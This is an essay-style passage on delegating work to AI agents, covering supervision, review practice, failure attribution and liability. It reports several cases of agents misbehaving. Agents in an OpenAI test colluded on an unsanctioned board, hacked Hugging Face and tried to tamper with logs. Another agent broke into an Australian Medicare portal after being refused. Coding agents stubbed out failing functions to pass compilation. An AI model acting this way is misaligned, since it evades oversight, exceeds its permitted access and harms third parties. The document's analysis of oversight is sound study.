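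This result requires a checker who misses very few wrong tables. The chain succeeds on only about a quarter of attempts, so she has to reject roughly three tables for every one she accepts. If she misses one wrong table in ten, about 22% of the tables she accepts will be wrong. Demirer and colleagues assume that she misses none and that checking a table takes no longer when AI has also done the earlier steps. In the contract job, however, a table can look tidy even when it is based on a misread clause. Adding a check after the interpretation would raise the total only to 16.7 minutes, which seems worthwhile if errors are easier to see at that stage.

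The order of the steps also matters. In another of the paper's examples, AI is fairly good at two steps out of four. If the two are adjacent, AI can do them as a chain and the job takes 24.2 units of time. If a difficult step separates them, doing everything by hand is fastest, and the job takes 28. Counting the steps AI can do will therefore overstate what a firm gains from AI when those steps are separated.

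Improvements in AI may also have little effect for a while and then a large one. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until the AI's quality reaches 0.5, on a scale where 1 means it never fails. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the firm uses AI for the easier step, and above that it has AI do both steps in a chain.

Over longer periods, firms can also redraw jobs. The paper sets a worker's rate of pay at the sum of the skills her job requires, which she earns even while doing the simplest part of it. Firms can avoid paying for idle skill by making jobs narrower, but handing work from one person to another takes time. In the paper's example, hiring one worker at a rate of 4 to do two tasks is cheapest because a hand-over between them would be slow. If AI does the harder task and leaves a person only a simple check, a lower-paid worker makes the hand-over, so it costs less, and the firm does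 better with two workers at a rate of 1 each. With other numbers, AI would make jobs broader, so Demirer and colleagues make no general prediction about whether jobs will narrow or broaden.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in records of how people use Claude. Anthropic had matched millions of conversations to tasks in O*NET, the database of occupations that Cohere also used. The researchers took these labels for about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. They also used 525 business processes, such as procurement, for which practitioners had written down the order of the steps.

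AI-performed tasks cluster. The average run of them was 1.45 tasks long in the occupations and 1.16 steps long in the business processes, both longer than chance would produce. A task was also 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task next to it did, in comparisons within occupational groups or between similar tasks. The difference was close to zero for tasks two places away.

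The evidence is mixed on whether AI does less work when the steps it can do are scattered. In the business processes, AI did less of the work where these steps were further apart. Across occupations, the effect was small and not statistically significant. An earlier draft, *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025), reported substantially less AI use in occupations with scattered steps, but that claim no longer holds.

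These are associations, and clustering is weaker evidence for chains than it looks. The records do not show whether a person checked the work between two neighbouring tasks, which would make them two uses of a tool rather than a chain. Neighbouring tasks may also both suit AI for a shared reason, such as relying on the same document.

Evidence on Ide and Talamàs's model is less direct. They cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of a customer support centre, where an AI assistant made less-skilled staff much more productive but did little for experienced staff. Ide and Talamàs expect this pattern from AI that only advises. They also cite a 2024 study of job advertisements, which found fewer for entry-level office work and more for executives after ChatGPT appeared. They take this as a sign that firms see AI as a basic autonomous worker.

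Both findings fit the model, but partly because the model can fit either pattern, depending on whether one classes the AI as autonomous. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it answered one request at a time, so it is hard to call it autonomous. Interest rates were also rising then, which may have reduced entry-level hiring. The support-centre study measured productivity at a single company, while the model predicts wages across an economy.

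OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday gives a rough idea of how many agents a person can direct. If researchers spent all their time helping agents, each agent would take up about a third of a person's time. The true share is smaller, because researchers also do their own work and may not have enough tasks to hand over. Still, three agents per person is far fewer than the 50 in the worked example.

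Coordination among agents also still seems poor. Imas and colleagues cite an interview in which OpenAI's Noam Brown credited such coordination with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier. They see no large effects of AI on employment so far, but describe leaner start-ups, flatter organisations and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. These observations fit both their account of AI that is good at tasks but bad at teamwork and basic autonomous AI in Ide and Talamàs's model, so they don't favour either one.

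### What would settle the question

A firm with many similar offices could give them all the same AI model and vary only what it may do. In some offices, staff would do the work and ask it for advice. In others, it would do the work and pass exceptions to staff. The firm would record output, errors found later, time spent on checking and on exceptions, and who moved into which role. This would measure *h* and the time checking takes, the two numbers that most affect the expert's gain. It would be evidence against Ide and Talamàs's model if the AI knew about as much as ordinary staff and its autonomy still pushed people out of problem-solving into routine work.

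A test of chaining could use the same offices. The firm would remove the check between two steps for a random half of the jobs, plant some known errors, and count how many the final check caught. If the final check missed many, long chains would be much less attractive than the model implies.

Neither experiment would show what happens to wages, because a single firm has to pay roughly what other firms pay. To study wages, researchers would need the rules on autonomy to change across a whole labour market. For example, a profession might let AI complete routine work without a person's approval in some regions before others. Researchers could then compare the pay of junior and senior staff across regions over several years, long enough for firms to reorganise jobs.

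## How people can supervise planners and teams

The number of agents one person can direct depends largely on how quickly she can check their work. She can also save time by choosing where to check. A firm can require human approval of every step, the plan, the exceptions or the finished results, and each choice lets different mistakes through.

| Approval of | What it catches | What it misses | Time in the contract job |
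|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | A harmful action before it happens, such as a letter to a supplier | A misread clause inside a harmless-looking step | 28 hours, for 10,000 actions at ten seconds each |
| The plan | A wrong rule or a missing instruction, before it affects any contract | Anything that goes wrong in carrying out the plan | One hour |
| The exceptions | Cases that the readers know are difficult | Errors that the readers don't notice | About four hours, for 50 exceptions at five minutes each |
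| The finished results | Unflagged errors, in the results that someone checks | Harm already done along the way | 33 hours for all 1,000 at two minutes each, or 3.3 hours for a random 100 |

The times are invented, and the first row assumes that an agent takes ten actions per contract. In ten seconds, a reviewer can see that an agent is about to open a file, but can't judge whether it interpreted the last one correctly. Approving every step therefore finds few of the errors that checking every result would find, though it takes nearly as long.

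Having a person approve every action is also mostly unnecessary, because a firm can undo most actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and classed 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a person would need to approve about 80 of every 10,000 actions if only irreversible ones required approval. Claude did the classifying, and almost half the actions came from software work, so the share could be quite different in an accounts department.

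*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes writing such limits down in advance as a "delegation envelope". The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and outside it must refer the matter to a person or do nothing. In the paper's example, an agent may rebook an employee's trip if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. An action must do what the person asked, rest on acceptable evidence, follow a permitted method and have the right authority behind it. The more harm an action could do, the surer the agent must be that it meets all four conditions.

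They add that steps that are each permitted can be forbidden in combination. A company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. Somebody approving one step at a time could easily miss a forbidden combination. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test these ideas. An agent that is wrongly confident would also still act. For the contracts, the safest limits are those that ordinary software can enforce, such as giving the readers no way to write to suppliers.

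### Supervising the contract job in 8.5 hours

Suppose the finance manager reviews the plan for an hour and settles 50 exceptions at five minutes each, and a clerk checks 100 random results at two minutes each. Together they spend 8.5 hours, about a quarter of the time needed to check everything.

Checking a sample of 100 contracts instead of all 1,000 leaves errors in place. If 2% of the results are wrong, a full check would find about 20 errors and the sample would find about two. The sample has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of containing no errors. Even a clean sample only rules out error rates above about 3% (with 95% confidence), so up to about 30 contracts could still be wrong.

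Random checks are better for estimating the error rate than for finding errors. At a rate of 2%, the clerk has to check 50 contracts to find one mistake, which takes 100 minutes and costs $50 if she earns $30 an hour. Checking the remaining 900 results makes sense only if an uncaught error costs the firm more than $50 on average. The firm could also tell the readers to flag more doubtful cases. Each takes the clerk five minutes to check, so she would find errors faster this way than by random checks if more than one in 20 of the extra cases is wrong.

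Two minutes may also be too short. The clerk can compare a price in the table with the clause that supports it, but she won't find an amendment that the reader never opened. The full check would probably also miss some of the 20 errors.

The order of the checks matters as well. If the rule for rebates is wrong and affects 300 contracts, the firm should learn this before the readers finish. Running 20 randomly chosen contracts first and checking them all takes 40 minutes, and the chance that none of the 20 has the problem is less than 0.1%. This batch is much less likely to reveal scattered errors. At a 2% error rate, it would show no errors two times out of three, so it can supplement the final sample but can't replace it.

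### What Claude Code users do

People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving every step. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the program run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

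Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* questions this, pointing out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Their interruption rate nearly doubled, but from a low base. The rate also covers all sessions, so it doesn't show how closely people watched when they had turned approvals off. Experienced users may also have interrupted more because they attempted harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start.

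Among Anthropic's other customers, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic's main explanation for the difference is that approving each action becomes impractical as the number of actions grows.

In the study, Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped, it offered the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time and requested approval for an action 11% of the time. But in 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in those cases Claude had kept working when it needed help. Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping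 at the wrong moments.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its data support the claim that people abandon step-by-step approval when they can, but not that monitoring catches as much as approval does. Anthropic also notes that monitoring is easier in software, where people can run the code, than in law or finance, where checking may take as much expertise as doing the work.

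### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they join the main code.

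The company reached its target after ten months. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers did not do less work as the number of pull requests grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end of the year. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, and the number that no person had reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

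Reviewers at the company were short of time and spent less of it on all work, whether or not AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review, and took about 20% longer from first review to completion.

So far, this has done little visible damage at the company. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have been good enough, or much of the earlier human review may have caught little. It may also be that the defects have yet to surface, and He and colleagues claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality. There would be even less warning in the contract job, because an overpaid supplier has no reason to complain.

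Open-source projects show a pattern similar to the one at the company with unlimited AI budgets, which by itself is a narrow basis for a general claim. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied public AI projects from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use throughout the period. For the group the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. That group already had less review before coding agents were used, so agents can explain only part of the gap. In another sample of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review.

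### One engineer and about 50 workflows

A single engineer can supervise a very large job if the checks are good enough. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, a job he estimates would have taken three engineers about a year.

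Sumner spent about three hours planning with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code, and Claude wrote the plan up as a guide. Other agents reviewed the guide, and Sumner read it himself. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

Sumner ran the work in about 50 workflows, with at most four going at once. At the peak, those four had about 64 agents between them. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but none of the writer's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume the change was wrong.

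The person supervising the agents read their output for signs of trouble instead of approving each step. When he found some, he changed the instructions rather than repairing the code by hand. About two minutes into the main run, agents were undoing one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later he asked for code that would compile, and some agents replaced the failing functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

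The final check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million comparisons and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, then accepted more than a million lines of new code. Users and developers have since found 19 faults that the translation introduced, and his team has fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently, so they are easy to miss when comparing the old and new code side by side. Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it was already using the new version of Bun.

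This is one success, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. He doesn't say how many hours he spent supervising. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. His method relied on tests that people had built up over years for a different purpose. For the contracts, the nearest substitute for those tests would be to mix in a few dozen contracts whose correct terms the firm already knows and check whether the readers get them right.

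### The Hugging Face incident

Sumner's agents interfered with one another by accident, and he could see it happening. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills cooperated in ways nobody had approved and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and 13, although each ran in its own sandbox, a closed environment. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language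 account from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), gives figures of more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 agents in the attack itself.

Someone supervising a single agent can follow its actions in its own record. With 1,200 agents, a reviewer who opened one record would have seen one agent misbehaving but could have missed that hundreds of others were helping. Reading all 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take 194 hours, which is longer than the week of the incident. A team therefore needs software that monitors messages between agents and alerts a person to anything unexpected. The record also has to be stored where the agents can't alter it, since Greenblatt says these agents tried to tamper with logs.

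Stopping one agent is also less effective when it belongs to a team, because the others keep whatever it has already told them. OpenAI had decided that these agents would work separately, but they found a way to communicate. This weakens Drexler's argument that collusion between AI systems is fragile because designers decide which of them can communicate.

OpenAI also had warnings. Its technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. Having people approve exceptions works only if someone has the time and authority to respond.

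The incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents would behave like this. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could break into computer systems, while contract readers are not given that task and, with sensible permissions, could not carry it out. There was also no comparison with a single agent, which might have escaped too. But the agents became a team without anyone setting them up as one. A firm that runs 1,000 separate contract readers should therefore make sure they really are separate, for example by letting each one write only to its own results file.

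### Whether a planner makes supervision easier

A planner gives the finance manager one short document to read, and any correction she makes there reaches every reader. This fits Drexler's proposal that people should keep the choice of plan for themselves. A planner can also sort the exceptions, so if the 50 cases involve only eight different questions, the manager could settle them in 40 minutes instead of four hours. And if the readers are supposed to communicate only with the planner, any message between two readers is a clear sign of trouble, whereas it would look normal in a team whose members debate freely.

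Microsoft, which sells AI agents, says the person supervising them designs the system, sets policy and decides where to intervene. It adds that "accountability doesn’t scale with delegation", so the means of reviewing work must grow as people delegate more. It also warns against delegating work without a clear specification and a measurable standard of quality, because faults then build up unnoticed.

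The argument against planners is that more work happens between checks. If an agent needs three minutes per contract, one agent finishes 20 contracts in an hour, but 50 agents under a planner finish all 1,000. A manager who checks every hour would find the whole job done, possibly with the wrong rule. The plan she approved may also have changed. Cursor's planners revise their plans as reports come in, and agents often depart from their own plans.

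She also depends on the planner for what she knows about the job. If it settles a disputed clause by itself, the clause never appears among her exceptions. Over time, she may read fewer contracts and become less able to tell whether a plan is sensible. At the company that doubled its output, approvals without comment increased, which suggests that people under pressure will approve plans quickly too.

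The firm can easily limit the damage from speed by stopping the job after the first 20 contracts, and it can require new approval whenever the planner changes the discrepancy rule. The planner's control over what the manager sees is a more serious problem. The 100 results she checks should be a random sample of everything the readers produced, including cases the planner says it has settled, and the planner should never choose them. With these safeguards, a planner probably makes the contract job easier to supervise, because the rule is the most likely source of large errors and she can read it. For a job whose plan changes every hour, a single agent may be easier to supervise because there is only one record to follow.

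A direct test of this would have to measure the errors supervisors miss. Anthropic counted approvals and interruptions, and He and colleagues counted reviews, but neither knew how many errors there were to find. A firm could run an experiment with planted errors: a faulty rule in the plan, a forbidden action, some misread clauses and an unauthorised message between agents. It would randomly assign similar jobs to a single agent or to a team with a planner, and give every supervisor the same 8.5 hours. Some supervisors would spend all their time on one approval point, and others would divide it among several.

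If supervisors of the planned teams found more of the faulty rules without missing more of the misread clauses, that would be good evidence that planners make oversight easier. If they missed more of the clauses or took longer to notice the unauthorised message, the firm would know which checks to add. The experiment should run for several months, since people who check carefully at first may no longer do so by the twentieth week.

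## Who answers when delegated work goes wrong

Suppose the firm withholds $5,000 from a supplier because the finished report wrongly shows that the firm overpaid. The firm wants to know which part of the system made the mistake so that it can repair that part. Even when nobody can work that out, the supplier can often still learn what it wants to know, which is who owes it the money.

### What the firm has to record

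The same wrong figure could come from faults in quite different places, and each leaves its traces in a different record.

| Where the fault lies | What happened | What the firm must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The discrepancy rule ignored unpaid rebates. | Every version of the rule, with who approved it and when |
| Assignment | The planner left out the supplier's last amendment. | The exact instructions and files that each reader received |
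| Worker | The reader had the amendment and misread it. | The reader's output, its model version, and every function call with its result |
| Check | The verifier approved a wrong table. | What the verifier saw, its verdict, and whether the check ran to the end |
| Outside service | A scanning company's software turned 3% into 8%. | The request, the text that came back and the time |

Firms are most likely to neglect records of what their systems received. If a firm keeps only what its systems wrote, it can't tell a component that never received an amendment from one that ignored it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, including everything each component received. With the full record, an AI investigator named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the exact step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description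 of the system, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%.

Armesto and Kolb define an action by its operation, object, content, actor, software channel and time. A log should record all six, because an agent may be allowed to draft a letter to a supplier but not to send it.

Even with a complete log, people can repair the wrong part of the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a chain in which outdated information produces a plausible but wrong plan, a worker carries it out faithfully, and a check catches the problem late. Replacing the worker would not help, because the error began with the outdated information. A check that crashes also needs a different repair from one that runs properly but can't detect that kind of mistake.

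### How well AI traces a fault

Research on automatic tracing started with the Who&When dataset. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gathered 184 failures from 127 agent teams, and three experts marked the agent and step responsible for each. A step counts as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest is responsible:

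i* = min { i : correcting step i would make the run succeed }

The experts spent 84 hours on this, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

On the same task, GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once, and the right step 14.2% of the time when it read the log one step at a time. The second figure is barely above the roughly 12% that random guessing would score. The two figures come from different methods, although the paper's summary attributes both to "the best method".

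Later results are better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked current models the question directly. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept GPT-4o but gave it a procedure that works backwards from the wrong answer, marks where errors enter, spread or get corrected, and looks separately for agents stuck in a loop. The procedure then checks, for each of up to four suspect steps, whether fixing that step would have saved the run. In the table, short runs have at most ten steps and long ones up to 130.

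| Approach | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess, short runs | | 29% | 19% |
| Random guess, long runs | | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o with the procedure, short runs (Liao and colleagues) | 126 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o with the procedure, long runs | 58 | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 asked directly, short runs (Zheng and colleagues) | about 63 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 asked directly, long runs | about 28 | 82.1% | 35.7% |

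An old model with a good procedure does about as well as a new model without one. The comparison is rough because Opus 5's last score seems to be 10 of 28 steps, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 21% to 54%.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked 289 runs and disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. They often had different ideas of how the agents should have done the job. One expected them to search the web first, while another accepted writing code first. Agreement also varies with the type of work. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), it was 0.91 for customer service runs of about 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs of about 120, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

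Researchers also disagree about how to decide which part is at fault. If a reader misreads a rebate and the verifier approves the result, the reader is at fault under the Who&When definition, because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the verifier, because the job could still have been saved until the verifier failed to catch the mistake. The firm should probably repair both, but a contract that makes the supplier of the faulty part pay would have to specify which definition applies.

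Very high scores in this field deserve suspicion. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs of a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, because attribution on them is nearly perfect. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show how that can happen. The dataset's makers had planted errors in working runs, and in one system this left no written reasoning after the faulty step. Choosing the last step with any reasoning, whatever it said, was therefore right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. Two models without this training lost at most 9 points, but GPT-4.1, the best of those tested, had originally found only 58.8% of the errors.

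Automatic tracing is still useful for deciding what to repair. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, even the weak methods identified the agent that failed most often across many runs. *VERSE* (2026) reports that an AI supervisor's first guess at the type of fault was right in 62.0% of 1,354 runs with planted faults. In the 45% of runs where its confidence was above 85%, it was right about 95% of the time. A firm could accept those answers and have a person examine the rest. But a method that finds the right step less than half the time on a long run is poor evidence in a dispute over one $5,000 payment.

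### The chain from user to outside service

In the contract job, the finance manager gives the task to the firm's system, the planner assigns a reader, and the reader sends a scanned page to an outside company. Of these, only the manager, the firm and the scanning company are legal persons, so the planner and the reader can't owe anybody money, and the supplier will claim against the firm. The firm can then try to recover its loss from the scanning company or the model's developer, usually under contracts that limit how much it can recover.

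Two bodies of law might fill the gap in the middle, but neither fits well. Under the law of agency, a principal answers for what an agent does within the authority it was given or appeared to have. An AI reader that goes beyond that authority can't be sued personally, as a human agent could. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, add that developers are moving towards more general instructions, such as "go make $1 million", and that users may have no reliable way to restrict what an agent does in response. If the finance manager tells a system to recover whatever suppliers owe, it is hard to say which actions she did not authorise.

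Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, even if it was careful. Hadfield and Koh note that these rules tend to develop exceptions for unforeseeable behaviour by users and outside causes nobody could control. A developer could argue that the firm's own instructions, or the scanning company's text, caused the error. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, for harm such as injury or damage to private property. A supplier company missing $5,000 would have to rely on its contract.

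Responsibility is easier to assign when software makes a contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If a firm's software agent accepts a supplier's new price, the firm may well be bound by it.

### A chatbot's wrong answer

The best-known decision so far concerns a tool, the chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked it about fares for travel after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

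In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

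The tribunal didn't need to find out why the chatbot was wrong, because Moffatt had a screenshot of its answer. It held the airline responsible for the reply even though no employee had approved it. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a very simple case, in which a customer relied on a company's own statement.

### An agent in a government portal

The Medicare case was harder because the injured party didn't know anything had happened. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public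 data. It also read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal. Some accounts give June 18. |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach. |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. |
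| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff find the email. |
| September 24 | The government makes the breach public. |
| October 6 | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. |
| November 23 | The government releases almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the case. |

The breach went unreported for 83 days, and OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 of them. The government caused some of the later delay, because the news took nine days to get from Services Australia's inbox to the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to examine why government systems had not detected the breach themselves, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

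The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised at the hearing and called the response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, and had learned it was better to give partial information early. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that the company did not contact ministers because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts.

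OpenAI has since started monitoring models in training in real time, and it told the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. OpenAI supports mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering, and the Australian government plans an AI safety law in 2027. In October, ministers were still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. Offences of unauthorised access usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the breach.

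Nobody disputed that OpenAI had to answer for what happened, since it had built the agent, set the task and run the test. The agent had met refusals, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese's remark that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". If an ordinary firm had rented the agent for the same research, the firm could have argued that it had no reason to expect this from a research assistant, and the developer could have argued that the firm should have restricted the agent's access.

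Moffatt could hold Air Canada to its chatbot's answer because he received that answer himself. An agent can harm somebody who never dealt with its owner and has no record of what it did. For agents, a duty to notify injured parties promptly may therefore matter as much as a rule about who pays. The Hugging Face break-in had a similar gap, although Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

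### Proposals for longer chains

Hadfield and Koh discuss a rule under which every agent that makes contracts is registered to a person or company legally responsible for everything it does. An injured party would then always have somebody to hold to account, but the rule would go further than most existing law, which seldom holds people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor control.

The alternative is to let agents be sued in their own names, as corporations can be, with assets that a court could seize. But the owner would decide how much money the agent has. A firm could give a risky agent only $1,000 and leave its victims to share that, unless the law also required a minimum sum or insurance.

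Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and Emergent Liability Issues in LLM-Based Agentic Systems*, treat the chain of delegation as a series of principals and agents. They separate problems that can arise with a single agent, such as a poorly specified task, from problems that appear only when several agents work together. Their remedies are mostly technical: better methods for interpreting and testing agents' behaviour, ways to manage conflicts between agents, and systems that detect misconduct and stop it safely. These would help a court find out what happened, but the court would still need a rule about who pays.

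Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes more specific rules for handing work down a chain. A planner should delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and should keep dividing a task until each part can be verified. Each agent answers for the work it passes on and sends back signed confirmation that it checked that work. Permissions get narrower at each step, so the planner can't pass on more access than it has itself. At certain points, which the paper calls liability firebreaks, an agent must either take full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for authority.

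In the contract job, a firebreak could be placed where a reader wants to send pages to an outside company. The planner would have to stop until the finance manager agreed, and the log would record her agreement. The signed confirmations are less convincing because they prove that a verifier reported a check but can't show whether it checked well. The cheap verifiers in TeamBench approved about half of the wrong work they judged. The paper presents a design without experiments, so nobody yet knows how often its firebreaks would interrupt a real job.

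### Duties on firms that deploy agents

Few laws mention agents by name, but several apply to the firms that use them. The most detailed is the EU's AI Act. Its duties on firms that deploy high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The United States has no general federal law of this kind, but California has two of the most relevant state rules.

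| Rule | What it requires of the firm using AI | From |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | With some exceptions, no decision with legal or similarly serious effects on a person by automated means alone | May 25, 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (high-risk systems) | Oversight by competent people with real authority, monitoring, reports of serious incidents, and logs kept for at least six months | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
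| California, AB 316 | A firm that developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously | January 1, 2026 |
| California, privacy rules on automated decisions | Notice, a way to opt out in many cases, and an explanation on request, for significant decisions such as those on jobs and loans | January 1, 2027 |

AB 316 makes the result in Moffatt a general rule for California, though a firm can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause. The other three rules protect individuals in serious matters. Checking suppliers' contracts is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, so if the suppliers are companies, the firm's main duties come from its contracts with them. The firm should still keep its logs for more than six months, because a supplier may take years to notice a missing payment.

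### Whether tools keep responsibility clear

People who favour tools argue that a person decides whether to act on a tool's answer. When the finance manager spends five minutes on a disputed clause and decides to withhold the money, everyone knows who made the decision and on what evidence. With an agent, the decision might be one of 10,000 logged actions, and an AI investigator would quite probably identify the wrong one.

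The argument is convincing for the 50 exceptions, but not for the other 950 contracts. If the manager approves all 950 at ten seconds each, she finishes in under three hours. If 2% are wrong, she has approved 19 errors that she had no real chance of seeing. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The firm can use her approvals to assign blame, though she didn't judge those contracts in any useful sense.

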